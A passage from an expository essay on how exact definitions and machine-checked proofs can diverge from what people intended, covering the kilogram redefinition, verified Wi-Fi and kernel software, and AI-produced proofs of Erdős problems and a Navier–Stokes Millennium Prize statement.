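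Given E = hf and E = mc², the new definition makes a kilogram the rest mass whose energy equals that of photons with frequencies adding up to c²/h, or about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ cycles per second. This definition relies on quantum theory and relativity instead of the piece of metal used in the old one.

Before the change, the cylinder's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, and physicists had to measure the Planck constant, h. The change fixed the value of h, so the cylinder's mass became something to measure. It was one kilogram, with an uncertainty of about 10 micrograms. If the cylinder loses 50 micrograms over the next century, metrologists will be able to measure the loss.

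### How a Kibble balance works

Laboratories get from the Planck constant to an actual weight with a device that Bryan Kibble of Britain's National Physical Laboratory proposed in 1975. A coil of wire hangs from a balance in a magnetic field, and the operators use it in two ways.

1. They place a mass m on the balance and pass a current I through the coil until the magnetic force supports the weight. Then mg = BLI, where g is the local acceleration due to gravity, B the strength of the field and L the length of the wire.
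2. They remove the mass and move the coil through the field at speed v. The motion generates a voltage U = BLv.

B and L are hard to measure accurately, but their product appears in both equations and drops out when one combines them:

mgv = UI

Suppose, in round figures, that the coil generates 1 volt when it moves at 2 millimetres per second. BL is then 500 volt-seconds per metre, and supporting 1 kg takes 9.81/500 amperes, or 19.62 milliamperes. Both sides of the equation come to 0.01962 watts.

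Planck's constant enters through the electrical measurements. In the Josephson effect, a junction between two superconductors under microwaves of frequency f produces a voltage of nhf/2e, where n is a whole number and e is the charge on an electron. In the quantum Hall effect, a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field has a resistance of h/ie², where i is another whole number. The operators measure U against one Josephson voltage. They find the current by passing it through a resistor and comparing the voltage across it with a second one. When they multiply everything out, e cancels:

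m = h × (i n₁ n₂ f₁ f₂)/(4gv)

Apart from h, the right-hand side contains only whole numbers, frequencies, and quantities measurable with a clock and a ruler (in practice, a laser). But the calculation also relies on domain assumptions. It uses Newton's mechanics for the weight, which is accurate enough at a few millimetres per second, classical electromagnetism for the coil, and the quantum theory of solids for the voltage and resistance. If the Josephson formula were wrong by one part in a million, the definition of the kilogram would remain exact, but the balances would produce kilograms of the wrong size.

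Metrologists therefore wanted a check that did not share all these assumptions. Another group of laboratories measured the size of nearly perfect silicon spheres and the spacing of the atoms inside them, worked out how many atoms each contained, and calculated the mass from that. Before the vote, the committee responsible for mass had asked for and received results from at least three independent experiments, including both methods, with uncertainties of no more than 5 parts in 100 million. Realisations of the kilogram still differed by more than their stated uncertainties could explain, so from February 2021 national laboratories took their kilogram from an agreed "consensus value" instead of each relying on its own apparatus.

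### Who chose the new definition

Almost nobody outside these laboratories noticed the change, because the people who made it chose a value for h that matched the new kilogram to the old one as closely as anyone could measure. The largest practical effect was on electricity. Since 1990, electrical laboratories had used agreed values for the Josephson and quantum Hall effects, because their standards matched one another better than anyone could relate them to the cylinder. The volt in daily use therefore differed slightly from the official volt. The 2019 change merged the two, which shifted practical voltages by about one part in 10 million.

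Some scientists preferred to fix the mass of a carbon atom instead of Planck's constant, so that a kilogram would be a set number of atoms, which is much easier to explain in a classroom. Either definition would have agreed with the cylinder to within the uncertainty of the measurements. The metrologists chose Planck's constant largely because fixing it together with the elementary charge made the electrical standards exact, and they wanted one coherent system for electrical and mechanical units.

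The people who redefined the kilogram could not have deduced that choice from the old definition, which remained exact until it was replaced. A program written in 1950 to make one-kilogram weights, using the metal cylinder that then defined the kilogram as its standard, would have kept copying the cylinder as it drifted. People changed the standard because they wanted a unit that would stay the same over centuries and that any well-equipped laboratory could reproduce, and neither aim was part of the old definition.

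## Proved software that failed outside its proof

The metal cylinder still met its definition perfectly as it became less useful to the people who relied on it. Similarly, software can fail while a theorem about it stays true. Nobody had proved anything about the landing software at Warsaw and on Mars, so it can't illustrate this. But researchers had published proofs about Wi-Fi's security handshake, three server systems and an operating-system kernel, and each theorem guaranteed less than users wanted.

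### Two proofs about Wi-Fi and the step between them

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four short messages with the access point, usually a router, in what engineers call the four-way handshake. Both already share a secret, typically the network password. Each sends the other a fresh random number, and each combines the two numbers with the secret to calculate the same new key. When the third message arrives, the phone installs the key, meaning it starts to encrypt with it, and sends the fourth message to confirm.

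*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) formally proved that an attacker cannot learn the new key or impersonate either side of the Wi-Fi handshake, even by altering and repeating messages. Other cryptographers had proved that Wi-Fi's encryption keeps data secret so long as it never uses the same nonce twice with the same key. The nonce, a number meant for a single use, comes from a packet counter that starts at zero when a device installs a key and goes up by one with each packet.

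A toy cipher shows why a repeated nonce is dangerous. Suppose the key and nonce together generate the secret digits 8 5 2, and the sender adds them to the message digit by digit, dropping any tens. The message 4 1 7 becomes 2 6 9. If the sender uses 8 5 2 again, the message 3 3 0 becomes 1 8 2. An eavesdropper who guesses that the first message was 4 1 7 can subtract it from 2 6 9 in the same way to get 8 5 2, and then read the second message without learning the key.

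In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven in Belgium announced that Wi-Fi devices could repeat nonces. If an access point doesn't receive the fourth message, which confirms the third, it sends the third again. Many devices responded by reinstalling the same key, which reset the packet counter to zero. An attacker within range could cause this, but so could background noise that drowned out the fourth message.

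This finding left both theorems standing. The argument that Wi-Fi users were relying on had four lines:

1. The handshake produces a key that only the phone and the access point know.
2. If nobody else knows the key and no nonce repeats, nobody else can read the data.
3. No nonce repeats.
4. So nobody else can read the data.

He and colleagues had proved line 1, and other cryptographers line 2. Line 3 was false. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), explains that people had examined the handshake and the encryption closely, but apparently nobody had examined the two connected together. (KRACK is short for "key reinstallation attack".)

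Phones with Android 6.0 or later had a worse version of the problem. Their software cleared the key from memory after installing it, apparently because of a remark in the Wi-Fi standard, so reinstalling it put in a key of all zeros. The handshake key stayed secret, as the 2005 theorem guaranteed, but the phone no longer used it. Following the standard more closely would not have helped, because its pseudocode led programmers to reinstall the key. In a reply to a reader, Green adds that iOS and Windows rejected the repeated installation message.

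The fault lay mainly in the property that He and colleagues had proved. Users wanted their data to be secret, but the theorem was about a secret key. The key's secrecy had stood in for the data's secrecy, as the current in the electromagnet stood in for the position of the valve at Three Mile Island. The failure did not involve anyone's concept of secrecy splintering.

The machine model was also too simple. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 work, any one of which would have hidden the problem. The model left out the properties of the encryption, treated the handshake as a sequence of steps with no way back to an earlier one, and included only one of the several counters, which it assumed was always increasing. That assumption is false for some devices that follow the standard, though the conclusions about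 secrecy and identity still hold.

### Proving the repair

The first repairs came with no proof. Vanhoef and Piessens argued informally for one remedy, and the IEEE, the engineering body that publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different one. A year later, in *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens presented new attacks that defeated both remedies. One attack used a power-saving sleep mode that few people would have thought relevant to security.

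Cremers and colleagues therefore built a much larger model. It has seven types of state machine, which list the situations a device can be in and the events that move it between them. They cover both sides of the four-way handshake, the renewal of the key for messages to the whole network, and sleep mode. Devices can resend messages, and a message can wait in a queue while the key changes. The attacker controls the whole network and can learn some users' passwords.

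The researchers also gave the attacker in their model more power than real attackers usually have. This attacker learns the key as soon as two different messages are encrypted with the same key and nonce. If the protocol is safe against this attacker, it is also safe against weaker ones, so nobody has to work out exactly how much each kind of encryption reveals.

They then used Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof of a property or a sequence of events that breaks it. Without repairs, the model reproduced the known attacks. With two repairs, Tamarin proved that the keys stay secret and that each side completes the handshake with the partner it believes it has. One repair forbids a device from resetting the nonce of a key it is already using, and the other makes it delete the group key before going to sleep. The analysis needed about 70 lemmas (intermediate theorems) and two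 hours on an eight-core computer. The two lemmas stating that neither side reuses a nonce took nearly all of that time. In 2017 Green thought that protocols of this kind were close to the limit of what people could reason about, and hoped for help from machines.

The new theorem also has limits, which Cremers and colleagues list. They assume, for instance, that a single connection never runs both kinds of handshake at once. They believe this is the intent of the standard, but the standard is more than three thousand pages long. They did not determine whether an attacker can still make a device reinstall a group key, which might allow old group messages to be replayed even though the keys stay secret. Their theorem is about the design, so it does not cover mistakes in particular products. Some Wi-Fi chips, for example, kept transmitting data after a device had disconnected, a flaw known as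 Kr00k. This does not contradict the theorem, because the design doesn't allow that behavior.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Researchers can also prove theorems about working code, which removes one of those limits. In the 2010s, several groups did this for distributed systems, in which multiple computers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol to agree on the order of changes. These protocols are hard to program because messages can arrive late and machines can fail at any moment.

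Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, specifications and documentation, and built tools that duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They spent more than eight months searching the protocols for mistakes.

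| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Interface between proved code and its surroundings | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Proved protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the interface bugs came from false assumptions about networks and disks. Chapar is meant to guarantee that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Its proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. In one test, a client wrote "NA" and then replaced it with "Request", and another client read the request and wrote "Reply". A duplicate of the first packet then restored "NA", so a third client saw the reply but not the request. Chapar's developers correctly answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as their proof assumes, a defense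 the turnstile's programmer could also have made about the leaking hydraulic fluid.

One of Verdi's bugs came instead from the proof's model of the machine, which left out memory. A function generated from proved code builds a list of the entries that a recovering server has missed, calling itself once for each entry, and every unfinished call takes up memory. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function ran out of memory and crashed the healthy server that was helping it recover. Mathematically, the function returns the right list at any length. James Fetzer's warning about the difference between an algorithm and a physical machine applies literally here, but adding memory to the model or testing how much the program uses is ordinary engineering.

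### When the property is wrong

IronFleet's specification bug concerned repeated requests. If a client sends a server a request to add 100 to an account and gets no reply, it will send the request again, and the server should add the 100 only once. IronFleet's code detected repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap by changing seven lines to disable the check, and the altered program still passed verification.

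The developers did not consider this a bug. They already knew that the specification left out repeats, and they understood "linearizability", the property they had proved, to allow them. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect the stronger guarantee. So two groups of specialists could each define the word exactly and still disagree about what a proof of it should guarantee. The developers added a comment to the code noting the omission.

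Chapar's specification bug was in a test program that was supposed to check that a photo exists whenever a user's post says it has been uploaded. The programmer typed the name of the post instead of the name of the photo, so the program checked that a post already known to contain the word "Uploaded" was not empty. That is always true, which makes the check an accidental version of Ladkin's specification that every program meets.

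IronFleet could report that a proof had succeeded when it had not. A script read only the first message in the verifier's output, so it recorded a success even if a later message showed that the program searching for proofs had crashed. IronFleet's developers had also packaged that program with incompatible libraries, which made it crash. Together, these two mistakes could let any program pass, including one that asserted a plain falsehood. Neither mistake was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

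Fonseca and colleagues suggest testing specifications by breaking the code on purpose. Their tool makes random changes to a program, such as deleting a statement, and runs the verifier again. If the changed program still passes, the specification may be incomplete. The tool rediscovered IronFleet's gap this way, though for one function it needed about 8,000 attempts on average. They also recommend having people who did not write the specification write the tests for it.

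### What the proofs did prevent

The bottom row of the table is the study's best evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems have far more features and users, and they counted the bugs differently. Still, people who wanted to find protocol bugs searched the verified systems for eight months, which is a serious test.

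They attribute the result to redundancy. A mistake in the code is enough to make ordinary software fail, but verified software fails only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides the first. This protection is weaker when a single misunderstanding produces both mistakes, as it easily can if the same people write the code and the specification.

The 12 protocol bugs were about 2 per cent of the 555 in the sample. The storage software and the management tools accounted for 390. A perfect proof of the protocol would therefore have prevented few of the reported bugs, although a protocol bug can be among the most damaging.

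The bugs in the verified systems were also concentrated in a small part of them. The three systems have over 100,000 lines of code and proof between them, while the interface code is typically a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues used a testing kit that targeted the interfaces, the specifications and the tools, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no interface bugs.

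### seL4 and its list of assumptions

The developers of seL4, the verified kernel whose testing Paulson describes, publish their assumptions. A microkernel like seL4 is the small core of an operating system that must run with full control of the computer. It keeps other programs apart and lets them communicate only where they have permission. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and its proof about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more.

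*seL4* describes the original proof, which connects an abstract specification of the kernel to its C code. The developers later proved that the kernel enforces integrity (a program cannot change data without permission) and confidentiality (a program cannot learn another's secrets without permission). For some processors, they also checked that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

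The developers set out what remains in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct | A programmer made a mistake in them |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | A chip is faulty, or a cosmic ray changes the memory |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | A mistake in that code affects the kernel's behaviour |
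| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state | The kernel starts from a state that the proof does not cover |
| The developers have listed every condition for the kernel's own use of memory | They missed one, which the proof checker would not notice |
| Devices with direct access to memory do not misbehave | A device overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which information can pass | Programs can learn things from how long operations take |

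These assumptions are Zave and Jackson's W, written out for inspection. The developers argue that such assumptions are not a defect, because a reader can check a short list far more easily than thousands of lines of code. They also assume that their logic is consistent and that the proof checker handled this proof correctly, but they advise worried readers to examine the other assumptions first. Even if the list is complete, the proof covers only the properties that somebody chose to prove. The developers add in seL4's summary of the proofs that users may expect things of the kernel that these properties do not capture.

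The table's last assumption is the only one the developers know to be false. They write that the confidentiality proof is still valid, but that its conclusion holds "only for the channels visible in the model". It covers everything the kernel stores, but not timing channels.

### Isolation with and without a clock

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than the main one. Suppose two programs take turns on the same processor, and the first happens to use a lot of memory when a secret bit it holds is 1, and very little when the bit is 0. Heavy use pushes the second program's data out of the cache, so the second program runs a little slower on its next turn. By timing itself, it could learn the bit, even though the kernel never let it read the first program's data.

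The model behind the confidentiality proof has no clock. In the model, if two runs differ only in the secret bit, everything the second program can read is the same in both, so it correctly follows from the theorem that nothing has leaked. On a real processor, the two runs take different times. The definition of confidentiality is sound, but it can only compare what the model includes, so the fault lies in the machine model, which omits time.

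This comes closer to splintering than the Wi-Fi case does. Adding time to the model is a refinement in Armstrong's sense, because the new model maps back to the old one by dropping the times. "Isolated" had one meaning in the old model, but in the new one it could mean either that a program learns nothing from stored data or that it learns nothing by any route. Most people who care about secrets would choose the stricter meaning, and security researchers had known about timing channels for decades, so the surprise was small.

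If one program is allowed to send messages to another, when a message arrives also carries information. Someone has to decide how much of that timing information is part of the permitted message and how much counts as a leak.

In 2019 Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues proposed mechanisms for seL4 that they called time protection. The kernel gives each program its own section of the large shared cache, so that programs cannot push out each other's data. It resets the smaller caches, which it cannot divide, whenever it switches between programs. Resetting takes longer if the previous program left more behind, and that delay would reveal something about the program, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next one. On some mainstream processors the kernel could not reset everything that affected timing, so other researchers added an instruction for this purpose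 to an open-source processor.

By 2023 members of the same group had a machine-checked proof that mechanisms of this kind prevent such leaks. The proof assumes only that the kernel can either divide or reset everything that can affect a program's timing. It does not predict how long anything takes, which would be hopeless for a modern processor. It covers a general model of an operating system and does not extend to seL4's code. seL4's published assumptions leave timing channels outside the confidentiality proof.

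### Expert attacks on drones and helicopters

seL4 did well in a demanding practical test despite the gap about timing. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. It hired professional testers, the Red Team, and gave them six weeks with the source code and all the documents. At the start of the programme, they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and could, for instance, take over a small quadcopter in flight and lock out its operator.

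Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. Fisher and colleagues report that after 16 months the Red Team spent another six weeks attacking the new version and could not break in. This version did not yet run seL4. It used a different operating system and new programming languages that rule out common memory errors, and it discarded any message without valid credentials. The same kind of team had broken into the old software, so the result is good evidence that the redesign as a whole improved security. But so much else had changed that we can't tell from this test how much of the improvement came from the proofs.

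In the next phase the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. On each vehicle's mission computer, seL4 kept the critical software in one compartment and ordinary, unverified Linux software in another. This time the Red Team began with full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment and could run any code there. They destroyed the camera software, as expected, but in six weeks they could not get out of the compartment or disrupt the flight. In one test they attacked from inside the compartment while the quadcopter was in the air.

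This trial bears more directly on seL4, because separating the compartments was the kernel's job. The Red Team was trying to seize or disrupt the vehicle, so the trial tested integrity, the part of isolation that the developers had proved. The integrity proof does not depend on the false assumption about timing. Trying to steal a secret from the other compartment would have been a harder test. DARPA also ruled out physical attacks and assumed the hardware was correct, so the trials shared some of the proof's assumptions.

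The researchers had also been careful about what they proved. One of their theorems states that the quadcopter's motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the craft. They could not prove this for every message the operator sends, because an enemy can jam the radio. Jackson and Zave narrowed the zoo's requirement for a similar reason.

In the last phase, the team gave the helicopter a proved routine for deciding whether it is on the ground. Such a proof can rule out a failure to reset a variable, as on Mars Polar Lander, but it cannot rule out misleading sensor readings like those at Warsaw.

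### Does enlarging the model converge?

After each of these gaps appeared, somebody built a larger model that included it. If the models reach a point where they need no more additions, verified systems should eventually stop failing in unexpected ways. Otherwise, every proof will cover only the problems people have thought of so far.

CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C, has the most encouraging record. John Regehr and colleagues tested compilers on randomly generated programs and had found 325 bugs by 2011. Fonseca and colleagues count 11 of these in CompCert, located in a part that its developers had not verified and in its model of the hardware. The developers fixed the unverified part and then verified it. In six years of processor time, Regehr's team found no errors in CompCert's proved core of the kind they found in every other compiler they tested. However, a compiler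 is a favourable case because its input and output are both in formal languages, and a correct translation is relatively easy to define.

seL4's list of assumptions has also become shorter. The compiler has gone, and the developers have proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct. In principle, they write, further proofs could remove the assumptions about assembly code and the management of caches as well. But they do not expect the list to become empty, since "there will always be some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world left".

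Wi-Fi is a less reassuring case. The 2020 model covered far more than the 2005 one, and its proof dealt with whole classes of attack instead of just the latest example. But Cremers and colleagues warned that the model did not cover the wider design of Wi-Fi, and in 2021 Vanhoef announced further design flaws there, in how devices split large packets and combine small ones. By then the industry was also moving to a successor standard, WPA3, whose new method of agreeing on a key needed its own proof.

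So the process can converge for a fixed piece of software with a small, stable boundary. It is less likely to converge when the boundary keeps moving, such as when engineers add features or manufacturers design new processors. Enlarging the model also usually requires new assumptions. The proof of time protection turns "nothing leaks through timing" from an assumption into a theorem, but it depends on a new assumption about what the processor lets the kernel reset. That is progress if the new assumption is easier to check, which it probably is here because a manufacturer can design a chip to satisfy it.

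Attackers also make a difference because they search for weaknesses deliberately, whereas the water on the runway at Warsaw exposed one in the braking logic by chance. A published list of assumptions gives attackers somewhere to start. Keeping the list secret would be worse, since the engineers who install the system need it. To stay within seL4's proof, for example, they must leave out devices with direct access to memory or verify the software that drives them.

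Engineers can sometimes change the machine to fit the model instead of enlarging the model. Airbus's phased lift dumping did this, and so does the simpler of the two Wi-Fi repairs. If a device never resets the nonce of a key already in use, line 3 of the argument is true, and the proofs from before 2017 can then establish much of what people had thought they established.

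## Machine-checked theorems that said something other than intended

The proofs about Wi-Fi and seL4 rested on assumptions about physical devices. A theorem about whole numbers needs no such assumptions, so if formal definitions are immune to splintering anywhere, it should be in pure mathematics. In 2026 AI systems proved a great many theorems there, and computers checked many of the proofs. Some of the results were correct but answered a different question from the one people had meant to ask.

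### What Lean checks and what people must read

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean, and a small part of the program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, nobody needs to read it, however long it is.

Somebody needs to read the statement, the definitions it relies on and the list of axioms used. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, which reports on the proof discussed below, describes this as the crucial part that people must still do, because only they can judge whether the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove.

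Lean's conventions make it harder than it sounds to state a theorem as intended. Lean gives every division an answer, and defines 1/0 as 0. In the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 3 − 5 is also 0, because there are no negative numbers, and 3/2 is 1, because Lean drops the remainder. These conventions are exact and convenient, but they can mislead people who forget them.

### An exponent that rounded down

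In January 2026 the last of these conventions led to a mistake while the mathematician Terence Tao and others were putting results about prime numbers into Lean. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had translated an inequality they needed from ordinary mathematical notation into Lean, and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs, proved the translated version very quickly. A contributor then pointed out that it was the wrong inequality.

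Tao (2026) explains in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* that the statement used natural-number division in several places where it should have used ordinary division, including the exponent in n^(3/2). Lean therefore evaluated 3/2 as 1 and the whole expression as n.

| n | n^(3/2) as intended | n^(3/2) in the Lean statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

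Suppose a lemma is meant to show that a quantity is at least n^(3/2). When n is 100, a proof of the intended lemma has to show that the quantity is at least 1,000, but a proof of the Lean version only has to show that it is at least 100. Both statements are well formed and Lean can check a proof of either, so this is a plain case of misformalisation.

Tao thought the mistake was probably his, because he hadn't reviewed Copilot's translation carefully enough. The translation had passed Lean's type checker and "looked" right. The type checker had made no error, since the 3 and the 2 were natural numbers in the program. Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster data lacked the unit, but this program included the type, and Tao, a very good mathematician, still overlooked it.

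A person proving the lemma might have become suspicious because it was so easy. Tao warned that AI tools may not notice this, but he also expected later work to expose the error. If the next step needs 1,000 and the lemma supplies only 100, Lean rejects that step, and somebody has to find out why. People therefore eventually find and correct mistakes in lemmas, provided the final theorems are stated correctly. Tao called the episode a minor speedbump and still thought the tools saved time overall.

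The proviso matters a lot because no later step depends on the final theorem, so its statement can be wrong even when every step leading to it fits together perfectly. When people give an AI system a list of famous open problems, every problem on the list is a final theorem.

### Fifty correct answers to the wrong problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems in his papers, and Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, on the 700 problems then marked as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose rather than in Lean. A built-in AI verifier picked out 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians reviewed these and found 12 too ambiguous to grade, often because the question was open-ended. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with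 Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for the other 200.

| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the problem Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 did not solve the problem as intended. For nine of the remaining 13, a solution already existed in the literature. The other four seemed to be new, though the team's experts thought none would make a research paper by itself.

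Most of the misreadings involved a term with more than one accepted meaning. "Convolution", for example, combines two lists of numbers. In one version, the nth result uses pairs of positions that add up to n, and in another it uses pairs that multiply to n. Bloom's website explains its conventions on a page that Aletheia had not been given, so better preparation would have prevented some of these errors. In other cases, Erdős or the website had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy.

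Choosing only the correct proofs also selects for faulty statements, because a problem made easy by accident is much more likely to yield a correct proof than the hard problem its author had in mind. The result therefore doesn't mean that four in five mathematical statements are faulty. Anyone who runs a strong prover over a long list of statements should expect a disproportionate share of the first proofs to come from faulty entries.

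Lean would have helped with a different difficulty. Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051 appealed at one point to "standard comparison theorems". Of the five mathematicians who graded the answer, four accepted this step and one found it too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it. A Lean proof would have settled whether the step was valid, but it would not have moved any answer from the second row of the table to the third. Feng and colleagues say that formal verification cannot help with misread problems.

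Feng and colleagues use problem 75 to show why an expert has to judge whether even a formally verified proof answers the intended question. Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem, which the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. But outside experts explained that Erdős had misstated the intended problem in that paper, so comparing the formal statement with the source word for word would not have revealed the error.

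### Four ways to win a million dollars

Erdős died in 1996, so experts have to reconstruct what he meant. For the most famous disputed statement of 2026, the author was available for comment. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as air and water:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f  and  div u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is its pressure and ν is its viscosity, or internal friction. The first equation is Newton's second law. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up friction, pressure and f, an external force. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed.

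Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning reach infinite speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so a blowup would mean that the Navier–Stokes equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*. It lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

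| Statement | Space | Outside force | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite in all directions | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth for ever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in all directions | None | The same |
| C | Infinite in all directions | Smooth, chosen by the solver | For some smooth starting flow and some such force, no flow stays smooth for ever |
| D | A pattern that repeats in all directions | Smooth, chosen by the solver | The same |

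In A and C the starting flow must fade rapidly at great distances, and the fluid's total energy must stay bounded. The force in C must also fade rapidly, both at great distances and over time. Fefferman said he offered four options to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem.

A and C could both be true. If A is false, some smooth starting flow blows up with no force, which also proves C because zero counts as a smooth force. But C does not imply that A is false, because fluids might blow up only when a force pushes them in the right way. In that case, one mathematician could have solved the problem by proving that unforced fluids never blow up, and another by proving that a forced fluid can.

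According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts left the force out when they wrote the problem down because they assumed it made no difference. Two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, took the force seriously and worked out over several years how to use it to cause a blowup. However, the forces they used were not smooth enough to satisfy statement C.

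### What OpenAI's system proved

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D. According to the company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents, running at the same time on an unreleased model, found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. OpenAI's researchers had assigned some groups of agents to A and B and others to C and D, so the agents' instructions already included the easier reading of the problem.

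The theorem covers every positive viscosity. A fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on it within a limited region for a limited time. The fluid's energy stays bounded, but its maximum speed grows without limit as time approaches 1.

It is easy to make any incompressible flow obey the first equation by choosing u and p first and then defining f as whatever is left over. The proof in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* begins this way. The hard part is keeping f smooth while the speed becomes infinite. This is impossible for a single particle of mass 1. For example, if its speed is 1/(1 − t), its acceleration is 1/(1 − t)², so the force has to be 100 when t is 0.9 and 10,000 when t is 0.99.

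But a fluid also pushes on itself. In the toy equation dv/dt − v² = f, the v² term stands in for the fluid's effect on its own motion. If v is again 1/(1 − t), then dv/dt and v² both equal 1/(1 − t)². Both become infinite as t approaches 1, but they cancel exactly, so f is zero. OpenAI's system had to arrange a similar cancellation among the much more complicated terms of the real equations.

The flow it found is a shrinking vortex, in which fluid spirals in towards an axis and escapes along it. Each time the time left before the speed becomes infinite falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes about ten times narrower and ten times faster. Its height shrinks slightly more slowly than its width, so its volume falls roughly a thousandfold. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core's energy falls about tenfold, which allows the speed to become infinite with a finite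 supply of energy.

By itself, this vortex would need an unbounded outside force in a ring around the core. The system therefore added rapid pulses there. An extremely small outside push starts each pulse, the vortex feeds it energy, and friction later damps it out. On average, the pulses move momentum so as to cancel the unbounded part of the force, leaving a smooth force. Lei and Ren (2026) have since rewritten the argument for human readers in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, and its companion on the pulses, *Part II*. They regard the argument as a major advance on the prize problem.

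### The case for calling it a loophole

Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepted that the Clay problem was settled, but told Joseph Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved" (*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*). The objection is that mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion, whereas OpenAI designed its force to produce one particular blowup.

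Fefferman had given Quanta a similar reason for setting the problem in infinite space. If a fluid blows up inside a container, the walls may be responsible, whereas without walls "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". A critic can likewise say that the force may be responsible for the blowup. OpenAI answers that nobody put in an infinite force by hand, and that the fluid's motion produces the breakdown. Both descriptions are accurate, and the equations do not determine how small an outside contribution must be for the fluid to count as acting alone.

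Several groups at once took up the mathematical question of how special the force has to be. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, rely on the difference between smooth and analytic functions. A function is smooth if one can take its derivative any number of times. It is analytic if, in addition, its values in any small region determine its values everywhere else. The function e^(−1/x²), with the value 0 at x = 0, is smooth but not analytic. All its derivatives at zero are 0, as they are for a function that is 0 everywhere, yet it rises on either side.

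Their argument runs as follows:

1. If the force is analytic, the velocity is analytic too at every moment before the blowup. Having no force counts, since zero is analytic.
2. In OpenAI's flow, the velocity close to the singular point is perfectly symmetric around an axis. If it is also analytic, it must be symmetric throughout the surrounding region.
3. A symmetric flow whose speeds and gradients grow no faster than OpenAI's does not blow up, provided the force stays reasonably tame.

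So the force in this construction can't be analytic, and it can't be zero near the singular point. Howlett concluded that OpenAI's method would never solve the unforced problem. The theorem is a little narrower, because it applies only to flows with a symmetric core and those limits on growth. It leaves open whether some other kind of flow blows up without a force.

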